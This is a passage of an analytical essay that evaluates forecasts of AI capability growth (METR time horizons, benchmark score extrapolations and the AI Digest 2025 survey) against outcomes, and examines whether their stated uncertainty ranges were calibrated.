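Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, which fitted poorly, while the exponential had an R² of at least 0.96. These comparisons measure how well the curves fit past models, not how accurately they forecast. Kwa and colleagues rejected curves with more parameters because 11 models are too few to estimate those parameters reliably. They pointed out that the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so the data can't show whether or when growth will level off.

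Moss tested the choice of shape more directly. He fitted a single statistical model to METR's results, with an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task, and let ability follow one of four paths over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic and a power law can bend upwards, and the fourth path levels off. With the straight line he got a doubling time of 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. All four fitted about equally well, but their predictions for a 50% horizon differ greatly:

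| Path of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

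Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely changed his initial assumption about that date.

In a comment, Kwa guessed that the quadratic and levelling-off paths would do worse if the fit included models back to GPT-2. Moss added the older data and found much the same result, except for a visible kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no smooth path followed well. Either a kink or an upward bend would explain why the 2025 forecast was too low. After a kink, the doubling time settles at a new, shorter value, whereas on an upward bend it keeps shrinking.

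Recent horizons don't clearly favour either. The doubling time was about 112 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 and only 62 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which looks like continuing acceleration. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without public tasks, which makes the second doubling time 170 days and suggests a slowdown. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10% when METR left out those tasks, so the change to Opus 4.5's horizon probably wouldn't be large enough to reverse this. Whether progress seems to have sped up or slowed down in that period therefore depends on whether the estimates include about 34 public tasks, and mainly on the few hard ones that Opus 4.6 did unusually well on.

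Kwa and colleagues also give an argument for faster growth that doesn't rely on the data. They reason that a system able to do every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually outpace any exponential if anyone builds such a system. This doesn't establish when that would happen. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures timelines model, a forecast of when AI will automate programming, changing one parameter for how quickly the growth rate rises can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

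### Holding out tasks is not holding out models

Researchers have cross-validated the time horizon, but not in a way that tests a forecast. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced the logarithm with a flexible curve that could never fall as tasks got longer. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

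To check the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curve on four groups, predicted each AI model's successes on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. They held out whole families because tasks within a family are so alike that a model's result on one can reveal its result on another. Their two new methods had lower average errors than METR-style fits on all 12 combinations of score and weighting. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

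This is a good test of how well a curve measures a model that researchers have already run on many tasks. However, every fit included all 26 models, and release dates played no part, so Nguyen and Fithian never predicted a later model from earlier ones. They say they don't challenge the exponential growth in the plot. A method could win their comparison and still forecast poorly, because a better estimate of GPT-4's horizon doesn't show how quickly its successors will improve. Moss's comparison of growth paths has a similar limit, since its score estimates how well each result can be predicted from all the others, including those of later models. Epoch AI's expanding-window test, which covered METR's horizons and Epoch's own index, did hold out later data.

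The better curve can introduce leakage into a replay. METR fits each AI model separately, so a new release leaves GPT-4's horizon unchanged as long as the tasks and their human times stay the same. Nguyen and Fithian estimate one curve from all the models together, so results from 2026 help to set the horizons of models from 2023. METR's own check, which left out one task family at a time, favoured giving every AI model the same β, and a shared β causes the same leakage. A backtest with either method therefore has to refit the curve at each forecast origin, just as a backtest with Epoch's combined score has to recompute the score.

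Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of general ability track METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the recalculated horizons do. The errors in doublings above are therefore reasonable measures of how far the trend underestimated ability on these tasks. How that ability translates into hours is less certain, especially beyond the longest tasks, where there is no data and the curve could turn flat or steep. The one-month horizon in the 2025 forecast is well within that unmeasured range.

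METR added Claude Mythos to its plot in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest that METR considers reliable on its current tasks. The 2025 trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reaches only about four hours by then. The forecast was too low by about two doublings or more, and the current tasks are too short to show how much more.

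## Forecasts published in advance and scored when they came due

METR's trend was one of several forecasts published in early 2025 that can now be scored. Two others predicted how well the best AI agents would perform at the end of that year. Pimpale and colleagues extended a fitted curve, using the method that came second in their backtest, which predicts Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating. AI Digest asked people for their own estimates in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, because there was then a public argument about whether AI progress was about to stall. The two forecasts had three tests in common, so a fitted curve and human judgement can be compared on the same outcomes.

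*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey of 421 people who, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, forecast the best scores as of 31 December 2025. Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts for January 2026 in February 2025. Both sets of forecasts looked 11 to 13 months ahead, whereas some windows in the backtest lasted only two months. The survey's headline number for each test is the median of the respondents' own median estimates, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that ran the survey with AI Digest.

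### The tests and the errors

SWE-Bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects. The agent edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions. In each, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a program. The fastest human team took between two minutes and 25 hours, depending on the task. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2 or making code run faster on a graphics chip. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution, so an agent that beats the expert scores above 1.

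The survey also covered two tests that the curve did not. OSWorld measures everyday computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred math problems whose answers a computer can check.

Epoch AI recorded the outcomes below. Errors are in percentage points, except on RE-Bench. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, so two tests have a second starting score.

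| Test | Best score given to respondents | Fitted curve | Error | Survey median | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 87% | +6.1 | 88% | +7.1 | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | −16 | 62% | −20 | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 0.73 | −0.40 | 1.1 | −0.03 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | – | 60% | −12.6 | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | – | – | 40% | −0.7 | 40.7% |

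Both methods did much better than a naïve forecast that repeated the best scores from the end of 2024. On SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench together, where those scores were about 62% and 35%, the RMSE was 12 points for the curve, 15 for the survey and 36 for the naïve forecast. Over all four percentage tests, the survey's RMSE was 12 points and the naïve forecast's was 35 to 41, depending on whether o3's scores count.

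The same route had an RMSE of 9.5 points in the backtest, so an error of 12 points at a lead time of nearly a year is not much worse than expected. But that error comes from only two outcomes, and the forecast missed one of them badly. The curve's error on SWE-Bench Verified is also slightly uncertain, because Pimpale and colleagues give 87% in their results and 85% in their list of contributions. Using 85% would reduce the error to about 4 points.

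A second set of published forecasts put the scores of agents with simple tools and little tuning at 54% on SWE-Bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. Record scores can't be used to check these forecasts; someone would have to run models from late 2025 with the same simple tools.

### Why both forecasts for Cybench were too low

Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely mistakes. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing scores and had argued only that the tasks looked hard. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but Anthropic did publish the 82% score.

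The survey materials also gave respondents an outdated best score of 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binksmith and colleagues learned later that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Going from 35% to the median forecast of 62% is a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. The same gain from 45% would give 71%, so the missing result could account for about 9 of the 20 points. This assumes that respondents reasoned from the starting score, which some evidently did not.

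The curve was also too low, but its forecast involved no guess about what companies would publish, so none of this explains its error. A different weakness was that the 13 models with both an Elo rating and a Cybench score in Pimpale and colleagues' own runs solved only one to eight of the 40 tasks. Those scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where one extra task can noticeably change the slope. The team added results from public leaderboards for the main forecast, but noted that far less effort had gone into tuning agents for Cybench than for SWE-Bench Verified. If developers later made up for that, scores would have risen faster than the models' general ability, and a forecast based on Elo would miss that increase.

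Timing also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 set the Cybench record in November 2025, about five weeks before the survey's deadline. According to Anthropic's system card, it solved 82% of the tasks on average in single attempts, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months before. Had the deadline been the end of October, the survey's forecast of 62% would have been 2 points above the score of Anthropic's best model. Another developer may have had a higher score by then, so this doesn't prove that the forecast was on track, but it shows that one release can change the verdict on a forecast. The measurement is also coarse, because each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points. Anthropic did not run one of them, and counting it as a failure would lower Opus 4.5's score to 80%.

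### Why both forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified were too high

ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported that the 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified also came from Claude Opus 4.5. One pair of forecasts was therefore too low and another too high for the same model, so a general misjudgment of how fast AI was improving can't explain both errors.

Epoch AI thought survey respondents had sensible reasons for expecting a high score. They said that coding tasks suit reasoning models, and that companies tune their models for this benchmark because they like to lead their announcements with it. Some added that a benchmark usually saturates quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores did not end nearer 90%.

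Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them. A forecast of 87% or 88% therefore required a single agent to solve roughly every problem that any of those models had solved. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to 80%, since the analyses it knew of put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%. But that share would still limit scores to 90% to 95%, which matters for a forecast of 88%. Pimpale and colleagues let their curve rise towards 100%, and a lower ceiling would have flattened it sooner.

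The starting score was a problem here too. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't count it because the model had five attempts at each problem and got credit for the best. They accepted only single attempts, since a software engineer can't normally check a repair against the hidden tests. The best single-attempt score had risen to 62% in December 2024. A respondent who forecast 88% from 71.7% expected a gain of about 1.06 in log-odds. The same gain from 62% leads to 82.5%, less than 2 points from the outcome. The organisers updated the reference scores only several weeks after opening the survey, so other respondents had worked from 55%, which should have pulled the median down.

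The curve's forecast also mixes gains from better tools with gains from better models. To estimate how well the best publicly known agents perform, Pimpale and colleagues combined results from their own simple tools with leaderboard results, where nearly every entry used a different set of tools. The best tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. When tools and models improve together, the fit attributes some of the tools' benefit to the models and extrapolates it, so the forecast is too high if tools later improve more slowly. The published figures don't show how much of the 6-point error this caused.

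The errors on the two tests nearly cancel when measured in log-odds. The table shows the gain over the best scores at the end of 2024, taken as 62% on SWE-Bench Verified and 35% on Cybench.

| | SWE-Bench Verified | Cybench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| Survey median | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Actual | 0.95 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Both methods predicted about the same gain on each test, and both were close to the actual average. Neither predicted that Cybench scores would rise more than twice as much as SWE-Bench scores. Finnveden's forecast for PaLM was also accurate on average but had errors on the separate categories. An accurate average is of little use to a planner concerned with hacking ability in particular, because both methods underestimated that skill, which is the more dangerous error.

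### An RE-Bench outcome from five of seven tasks

The survey's RE-Bench forecast was 1.1, and Epoch AI's figure for the outcome is 1.13. That outcome is uncertain because the question covered the best score on all seven original tasks, while Epoch AI's figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google ran on only five. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the other two, fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions and building an agent for programming contests, were left out because they need internet access.

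If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 0.6 on the two missing tasks, its score over all seven would have been 0.98. An average of 1.5 would have given 1.24. The forecast of 1.1 would have been exactly right if the average had been about 1.0, which is possible, but nobody measured it.

The ceiling changes with the choice of tasks as well. Epoch AI lists estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks that run from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. Dropping two tasks could leave an average ceiling anywhere between 1.54 and 2.03. (Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, probably because they hadn't looked at the maximum. A median is not much affected by a few such answers.)

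Google DeepMind gave the agent 16 two-hour attempts at each task and took the best result on four of the five. On the fifth, the agent can't see its own score to choose its best attempt, so Google DeepMind averaged the attempts. The record when the survey opened came from different setups, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 0.61 with 128 half-hour attempts and o1-preview scoring 0.60 with 16 two-hour attempts. Part of the rise from 0.6 to 1.13 could therefore come from differences in test conditions.

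Epoch AI points to a bias in the other direction. The recorded outcome may be too low because a "best score" question can only count models that somebody has tested. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had no RE-Bench result, but might have scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

These doubts matter a lot for an error of 0.03 but much less for the curve's error of 0.40. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had made no improvement on the starting code in either missing task, its overall score would have been 0.81, above the 0.73 the curve predicted. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert score of 1 around December 2026, about a year after Gemini 3 Pro passed it on the five tasks.

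The curve and the survey forecast slightly different things, though. Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench scores for only eight models, all supplied by METR, which had told them that it hadn't put much effort into getting the best performance from the models. The highest score was 0.51, for the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 0.61 with 128 attempts. They knew that the limited tuning made their forecast cautious, so they didn't offer one for well-tuned agents. Multiplying their forecast of 0.73 by the ratio of 0.61 to 0.51 gives about 0.87, still 0.26 too low. Limited elicitation thus seems to explain about a third of the miss. The rest may come from the training of reasoning models, which they had warned could make progress faster than their curve.

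### How the announcement of o3 split the survey

The survey's most accurate forecast, 40% on FrontierMath against an outcome of 40.7%, was also partly luck. The best score was 2% on the day the survey opened. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of around 24%, already higher than the median forecast respondents had made for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before the o3 announcement was about 30 points below the eventual outcome and the median after it was about 10 points above, which puts the two groups at roughly 10% and 50%. AI Futures Project counts 138 of the 413 forecasters on the final leaderboard as answering before the announcement and 275 after it. The combined median fell between the two groups because the survey stayed open across the announcement. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its median would have been one of the worst forecasts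 in the table, and if it had opened at Christmas, its median would have been about as far off as the OSWorld forecast, in the opposite direction.

Later forecasters made the same mistake as the second group. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote up the results had said in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December, and thought even 75% was not unreasonable. About a quarter of the benchmark's problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so the researcher reasoned that a model that could solve most of the graduate problems would score close to 75%. But the difficulty levels did not reliably predict which problems a model could solve. The researcher also admits giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

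Extrapolating from 2% before o3 gave a forecast that was far too low, while extrapolating from the jump afterward gave one that was too high. A backtest with a single forecast origin in either month would have led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which way forecasters tend to err.

The respondents' main disagreement about OSWorld was over what made it hard. Optimists thought engineering effort would remove the obstacles, while pessimists thought agents would struggle to interpret what was on the screen, although agents can do much of the test without looking at a screen. The final score of 72.6% was level with the 72.4% that computer science students had managed, and 12.6 points above the median forecast of 60%. Epoch AI first published an outcome of 66.3%, which would have halved that error, and later corrected the figure. OSWorld's developers had also replaced most of the tasks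 during the year, so the starting and final scores are not strictly comparable.

### A curve against a crowd

The curve was closer than the survey by 1 point on SWE-Bench Verified and 4 points on Cybench. These gaps are too small to rank the methods. One more or one fewer solved Cybench task would change either error by 2.5 points, and both outcomes came from a single model in a single year. On RE-Bench the survey was far closer, but the curve had worse data. These results suggest that, at a lead time of about a year, the median forecast of a large group of interested people did roughly as well as a simple fitted curve.

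The crowd's forecasts are also not fully independent of the fitted curves, because the organisers showed respondents the recent record scores and many extrapolated from them. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI found that respondents with mid-range forecasts tended to rely on past rates of improvement, while those with the lowest forecasts gave little reasoning. A crowd that extrapolates will share the errors of a curve fitted to the same scores, and the similar misses on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified are consistent with this. Agreement between the curve and the crowd should therefore add little confidence in a forecast.

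Errors on different benchmarks are related too. Scores on the five tests tend to rise together, and Binksmith and colleagues found that most of the forecasts were positively correlated, so a respondent who was optimistic about one test was usually optimistic about the others. Five tests in one year therefore provide fewer than five independent checks. If new models had come out more slowly that year, most of the survey's forecasts could have been too high.

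The organisers recruited respondents through social media, a newsletter and their own contacts, which produced an unusual group. About three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad consequences. People who expect rapid progress should forecast well in a year of rapid progress, even if their reasoning is poor. All questions were optional, and 345 to 380 people answered each of the five benchmark questions.

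There is some evidence that the group's good result did not come from optimism alone. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others but did not score better. They averaged −0.014 on a scale from about −6 to 2, and the others averaged +0.059, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39).

A few people beat the median, some of them with a record in forecasting or AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, came third out of 413, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. Three members of AI Futures Project who gave their names came 10th, 16th and 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and worst on SWE-Bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had expected more progress than happened. A general expectation of fast progress would produce this pattern without special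 insight into the individual tests. With so many entrants and so few questions, some people would also finish near the top by luck. Eli Lifland of the same group, who ruled on the outcomes and chose the scoring method, kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, hosted the same questions, so its forecasts offer a small check on the survey's. In one snapshot, with three or four forecasters per question, the Metaculus forecast for Cybench was 62.3%, almost identical to the survey's. Its 77.3% for SWE-Bench Verified was 3.6 points too low, while the survey's forecast was 7.1 points too high. Its 52.3% for OSWorld was about 20 points too low, a bigger miss than the survey's. With so few forecasters, one new forecast could move these numbers a lot, and the SWE-Bench figure had changed by 12 points in a week.

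The respondents did worse on questions that had no benchmark to extrapolate. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI recorded $30.4 billion. As with Cybench, the organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure. They gave $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, when the total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' potential to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which Epoch AI counted as having happened. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. One event at 30% does not prove bad judgement, but it is another case in which a good record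 on benchmarks did not carry over to a question about risk.

### Other panels

Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and five co-authors to predict the best models' scores on MATH and MMLU. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of forecasters and studies their accuracy, reported that subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on both benchmarks and on QuaLITY, a test of understanding long texts. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

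The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in a newer panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, whom it surveys every month. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The 2026 forecast was therefore at least 19 points too low, and GPT-5.2 had matched the 2030 forecast years early.

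LiveCodeBench Pro keeps adding problems, so a model may score lower on a later set. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this won't undo the forecast's miss, because the question is about the best score and will resolve at 33% or higher. The panel's large miss contrasts with the results of the AI Digest survey, where the median forecast was too low on Cybench and OSWorld but too high on SWE-Bench Verified. The two exercises differed in participants, date and subject, so the comparison doesn't establish why the results differed, but it shows that "expert judgement" can produce very different forecasts depending on whom the organisers ask.

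Scoring forecasts early also creates a selection effect. A forecast of the best score by a future date can be shown to be too low as soon as one model beats it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the date arrives. A review that counts only the questions settled before their deadlines will therefore find only forecasts that were too low. The LiveCodeBench Pro miss is real, but a fair measure of the panel's bias has to include the later-settling questions on which progress was slower than expected.

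## Whether the stated uncertainty ranges held

Pimpale and colleagues missed the end-of-2025 Cybench score by 16 points. That would be an ordinary miss for a forecast with a range of 20 points either way, but with a range of 5 it would mean the method was much less reliable than claimed. Judging a forecast therefore requires a range as well as a central figure, and most of the ranges published with AI capability forecasts don't describe where the next model's result will fall.

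### What the published ranges cover

The most common kind of uncertainty range is an interval for a slope. Kwa and colleagues' range of 171 to 249 days per doubling and Ho and colleagues' range of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year describe how precisely past data determine an average pace. A single later model can't prove such an interval wrong, because models scatter around any trend.

Some forecasters project a trend to a future date using the uncertainty in its slope. Ho and colleagues expect a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They convert capability C into a time horizon with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). Their slope interval is 0.22 units per year wide, so over three years it spreads the horizon by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.22 × 3), or 11.4. The ends of their published interval differ by a factor of 11.5, so it seems to reflect almost only uncertainty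 about the slope, even though individual models also deviate from the trend and the conversion formula is approximate (R² = 0.85).

Ho and colleagues also draw error bars around each model's estimated capability. Each bar shows how far that model's capability can shift before the error of the whole fit rises by 5%. They attach no probability to the 5%, so the share of bars that should contain the true capability is unknown.

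Other ranges are for the measured outcome, not the forecast. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, from under 2 hours to more than 20, reflects measurement error, and Thomas Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The old trend's forecast of 144 minutes was less than half the measured value but still inside that interval, so this one result isn't enough to show that the trend was wrong.

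A fair test has to combine the forecast's uncertainty with the measurement's. Suppose a forecaster expects a horizon forecast to be right to within a factor of 3, and the measurement is good to within a factor of 2, which Kwa calls typical of METR's earlier estimates. If the errors are independent, the squares of the two factors' logarithms add, and the measured value should fall within a factor of 3.7 of the forecast. Checking only whether the two ranges overlap would be too lenient, because wide ranges nearly always overlap.

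Strict prediction intervals are less common. One example is Epoch AI's range for its capabilities index in September 2026. The 80% ranges that some respondents gave in the AI Digest survey also count, though they come from judgement rather than a formula.

### Ranges for a trend line and for the next model

The standard formulas for a straight-line fit show how the two kinds of range differ. For a line fitted to n points, the range for the line itself at a future date is

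forecast ± t × s × √(1/n + d²/S)

and the range for a new model released on that date is

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here s measures how far the points typically lie from the line, calculated by adding up the squared distances, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. The gap in years between the forecast date and the average date of the points is d, and S is the sum of the squared gaps between each point's date and that average. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and is 2.92 for a 90% range with four points.

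Ho and colleagues list the capabilities of four models that each had the highest score on their list at release, up to June 2024.

| Model | Years after GPT-4 | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1.17 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.27 | 1.81 |

The best-fitting line through these points rises by 0.148 units a year. The average date is 0.85 years after GPT-4, S is 1.01 and s is 0.050. With these values, the formulas give the 90% ranges below. Ho and colleagues did not publish this calculation.

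| Date | Lead time | Forecast | Range for the line | Range for a new model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | none | 1.77 | ±0.09 | ±0.17 | – |
| September 2024 | 12 weeks | 1.81 | ±0.12 | ±0.19 | 2.16 (o1-mini) |
| August 2025 | 14 months | 1.94 | ±0.24 | ±0.28 | 2.65 (GPT-5) |
| June 2027 | 3 years | 2.22 | ±0.50 | ±0.52 | – |

The extra 1 in the formula for a new model represents that model's own scatter around the line, which is the same at every lead time. The term d²/S comes from the error in the slope and grows with the square of the distance. At first, scatter dominates, so the range for a new model is nearly twice as wide as the range for the line. Three years out, the two ranges are almost equal because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the slope.

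Both outcomes landed above the range for a new model. OpenAI's o1-mini was 0.16 units above the upper end after only 12 weeks, and GPT-5 was 0.43 above it. Using 95% ranges, for which t is 4.30, would not have rescued either forecast. Neither formula has a term for a change of pace. They assume that the next models will scatter around the same line as the last ones, so a range can be arithmetically correct and still fail completely. (These figures flatter the forecaster slightly, since Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities partly from scores that came later.)

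### The three crossing dates

Pimpale and colleagues published ranges for dates instead of scores. They gave 95% intervals for when the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% on Cybench and the expert score of 1 on RE-Bench. They calculated each interval with a bootstrap, redrawing the data at random 10,000 times with repeats allowed, refitting the curve to each sample and recording the date when it reached the target. The interval covers the middle 95% of those dates. An ordinary bootstrap of this kind captures uncertainty about the curve but not how far the next record might land from it.

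All their distributions had a longer tail on the late side because the waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the slope. In the four-model example, the line stood at 1.77 in June 2024, 0.88 units below GPT-5's level of 2.65. At the fitted slope of 0.148, the wait would be about six years. The 90% interval for the slope is nearly symmetrical around that value, from roughly 0.003 to 0.29, but the corresponding waits range from about 250 years at the bottom to three years at the top.

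For a score of 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, the central date was March 2026 and the range ran from October 2025 to September 2027. According to OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese edition of its post on why the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding ability, the best score was still 80.9% on 23 February, up only 6 points in six months. At that pace, it would have reached 90% around November. On 7 April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, apparently the first published score above 90%. That was within the range and about a month after the central date, which is close for a forecast made more than a year ahead.

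That score comes from the model's developer. But *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, lists three models from three developers above 96% by 1 September 2026. A crossing as late as that date would still have been inside the range.

Those results also bear on Pimpale and colleagues' forecast that agents with simple tools would reach 90% in January 2028. All three runs on the Vals AI page used Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small agent program. Pimpale and colleagues used a different program, and their cap of 50 messages per problem may have been tighter. But if Mini-SWE-agent counts as simple tools, their central date was at least 16 months too late.

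The central forecast for Cybench was December 2026, with a range of April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 93% of the tasks in single attempts. The model crossed the forecast threshold ten months before the central date and about two months before the range began.

The Cybench score is open to dispute because Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks. Counting the other three as failures would lower the score from 93% to 86%. Anthropic later found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, and rescored its models on 35 tasks. Opus 4.6 then scored 100%, so it would need to solve only one of the remaining five tasks to reach 90% on the full set. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose to 89% on the same 35 tasks. The corrected scores strengthen the evidence that models reached 90% before April, so it is most reasonable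 to count this range as a miss.

The range for RE-Bench held, although the central date was 13 months late. The central date was again December 2026, but the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 1.13 on five of the seven tasks. If the two missing tasks would have pulled the score below 1, the score truly crossed 1 later, but still inside the range. The range would be wrong only if the crossing came before August 2025.

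### The ranges that have come due

The table adds two sets of ranges to these three. One is Epoch AI's interval for its index on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The other comes from the AI Digest survey, whose respondents could add 80% ranges to their forecasts. Epoch AI checked those ranges.

| Forecast | Central estimate | Stated range | Outcome | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of 90% on SWE-Bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 (95%) | April 2026 | Yes |
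| Date of 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 (95%) | February 2026 | No |
| Date of expert score on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 (95%) | By November 2025 | Yes |
| Best index score on 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0 – 170.8 (90%) | 167 | Yes |
| Five benchmark scores at the end of 2025 | One per respondent | 684 individual ranges (80%) | Five known scores | 81% of ranges |

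A forecaster can make any range hold by widening it, so a count of hits needs a penalty for width. One standard measure, the interval score, is the width of the range plus a penalty for each miss. For a 95% range, that penalty is 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside. Measured in months, the SWE-Bench Verified range scores 23, the RE-Bench range 93 and the Cybench range 116, where lower is better. The Cybench range was 36 months wide and missed by two months, which adds 80. The RE-Bench range held mainly because it spanned almost eight years, so it scores only slightly better than the Cybench range, which missed.

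The 81% in the last row is very close to the intended 80%, but the share of ranges that held varied widely between questions. It was 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, 70% on Cybench, and 58% for the AI companies' combined revenue, which is not in the table.

### How little a few ranges can show

If a forecaster's 95% ranges are calibrated and independent, the probability that three of them all hold is 0.95³, or 0.86. If the ranges are too narrow and contain the outcome only 70% of the time, that probability is still 0.34. A perfect record over three forecasts would therefore favour good calibration over 70% coverage by a factor of only 2.5.

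Two of Pimpale and colleagues' three uncertainty ranges contained the actual result. Exactly two of three would hold 14% of the time if the ranges were calibrated at 95%, and 44% of the time if their true coverage were 70%, so the record favours overconfidence by a factor of about 3. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of 70% coverage is now about 77%. But if Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two months later, all three ranges would have held and the evidence would have favoured calibration.

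Much longer records are needed to tell whether 95% ranges are calibrated. A forecaster whose ranges actually hold 70% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting nine independent ranges right in a row. For a slightly overconfident forecaster, whose ranges hold 90% of the time, it takes 29 in a row for the chance to fall below 5%. Even with 100 independent ranges, a calibrated forecaster's measured coverage would typically be off by about 2 percentage points.

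These calculations assume that the ranges succeed or fail independently, but they don't. All three crossing dates depend on the same extrapolated line for Elo ratings, and only the conversion from rating to score differs between benchmarks. If ratings rise faster than that line, all three central dates will be too late. The outcomes are also linked because one strong model can set records on several benchmarks at once.

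If a single shared error determined all three results, three calibrated ranges would all hold 95% of the time, not 86%, and three ranges with 70% coverage would all hold 70% of the time, not 34%. A perfect record would then favour calibration by a factor of only 1.4. The real errors are partly dependent, so the three dates provide weaker evidence than the figures above suggest.

The survey is an even clearer case because its 684 ranges concern only five outcomes in a single year, so they are not 684 independent tests. For example, everyone whose upper limit for Cybench was below 82% missed because of the same event.

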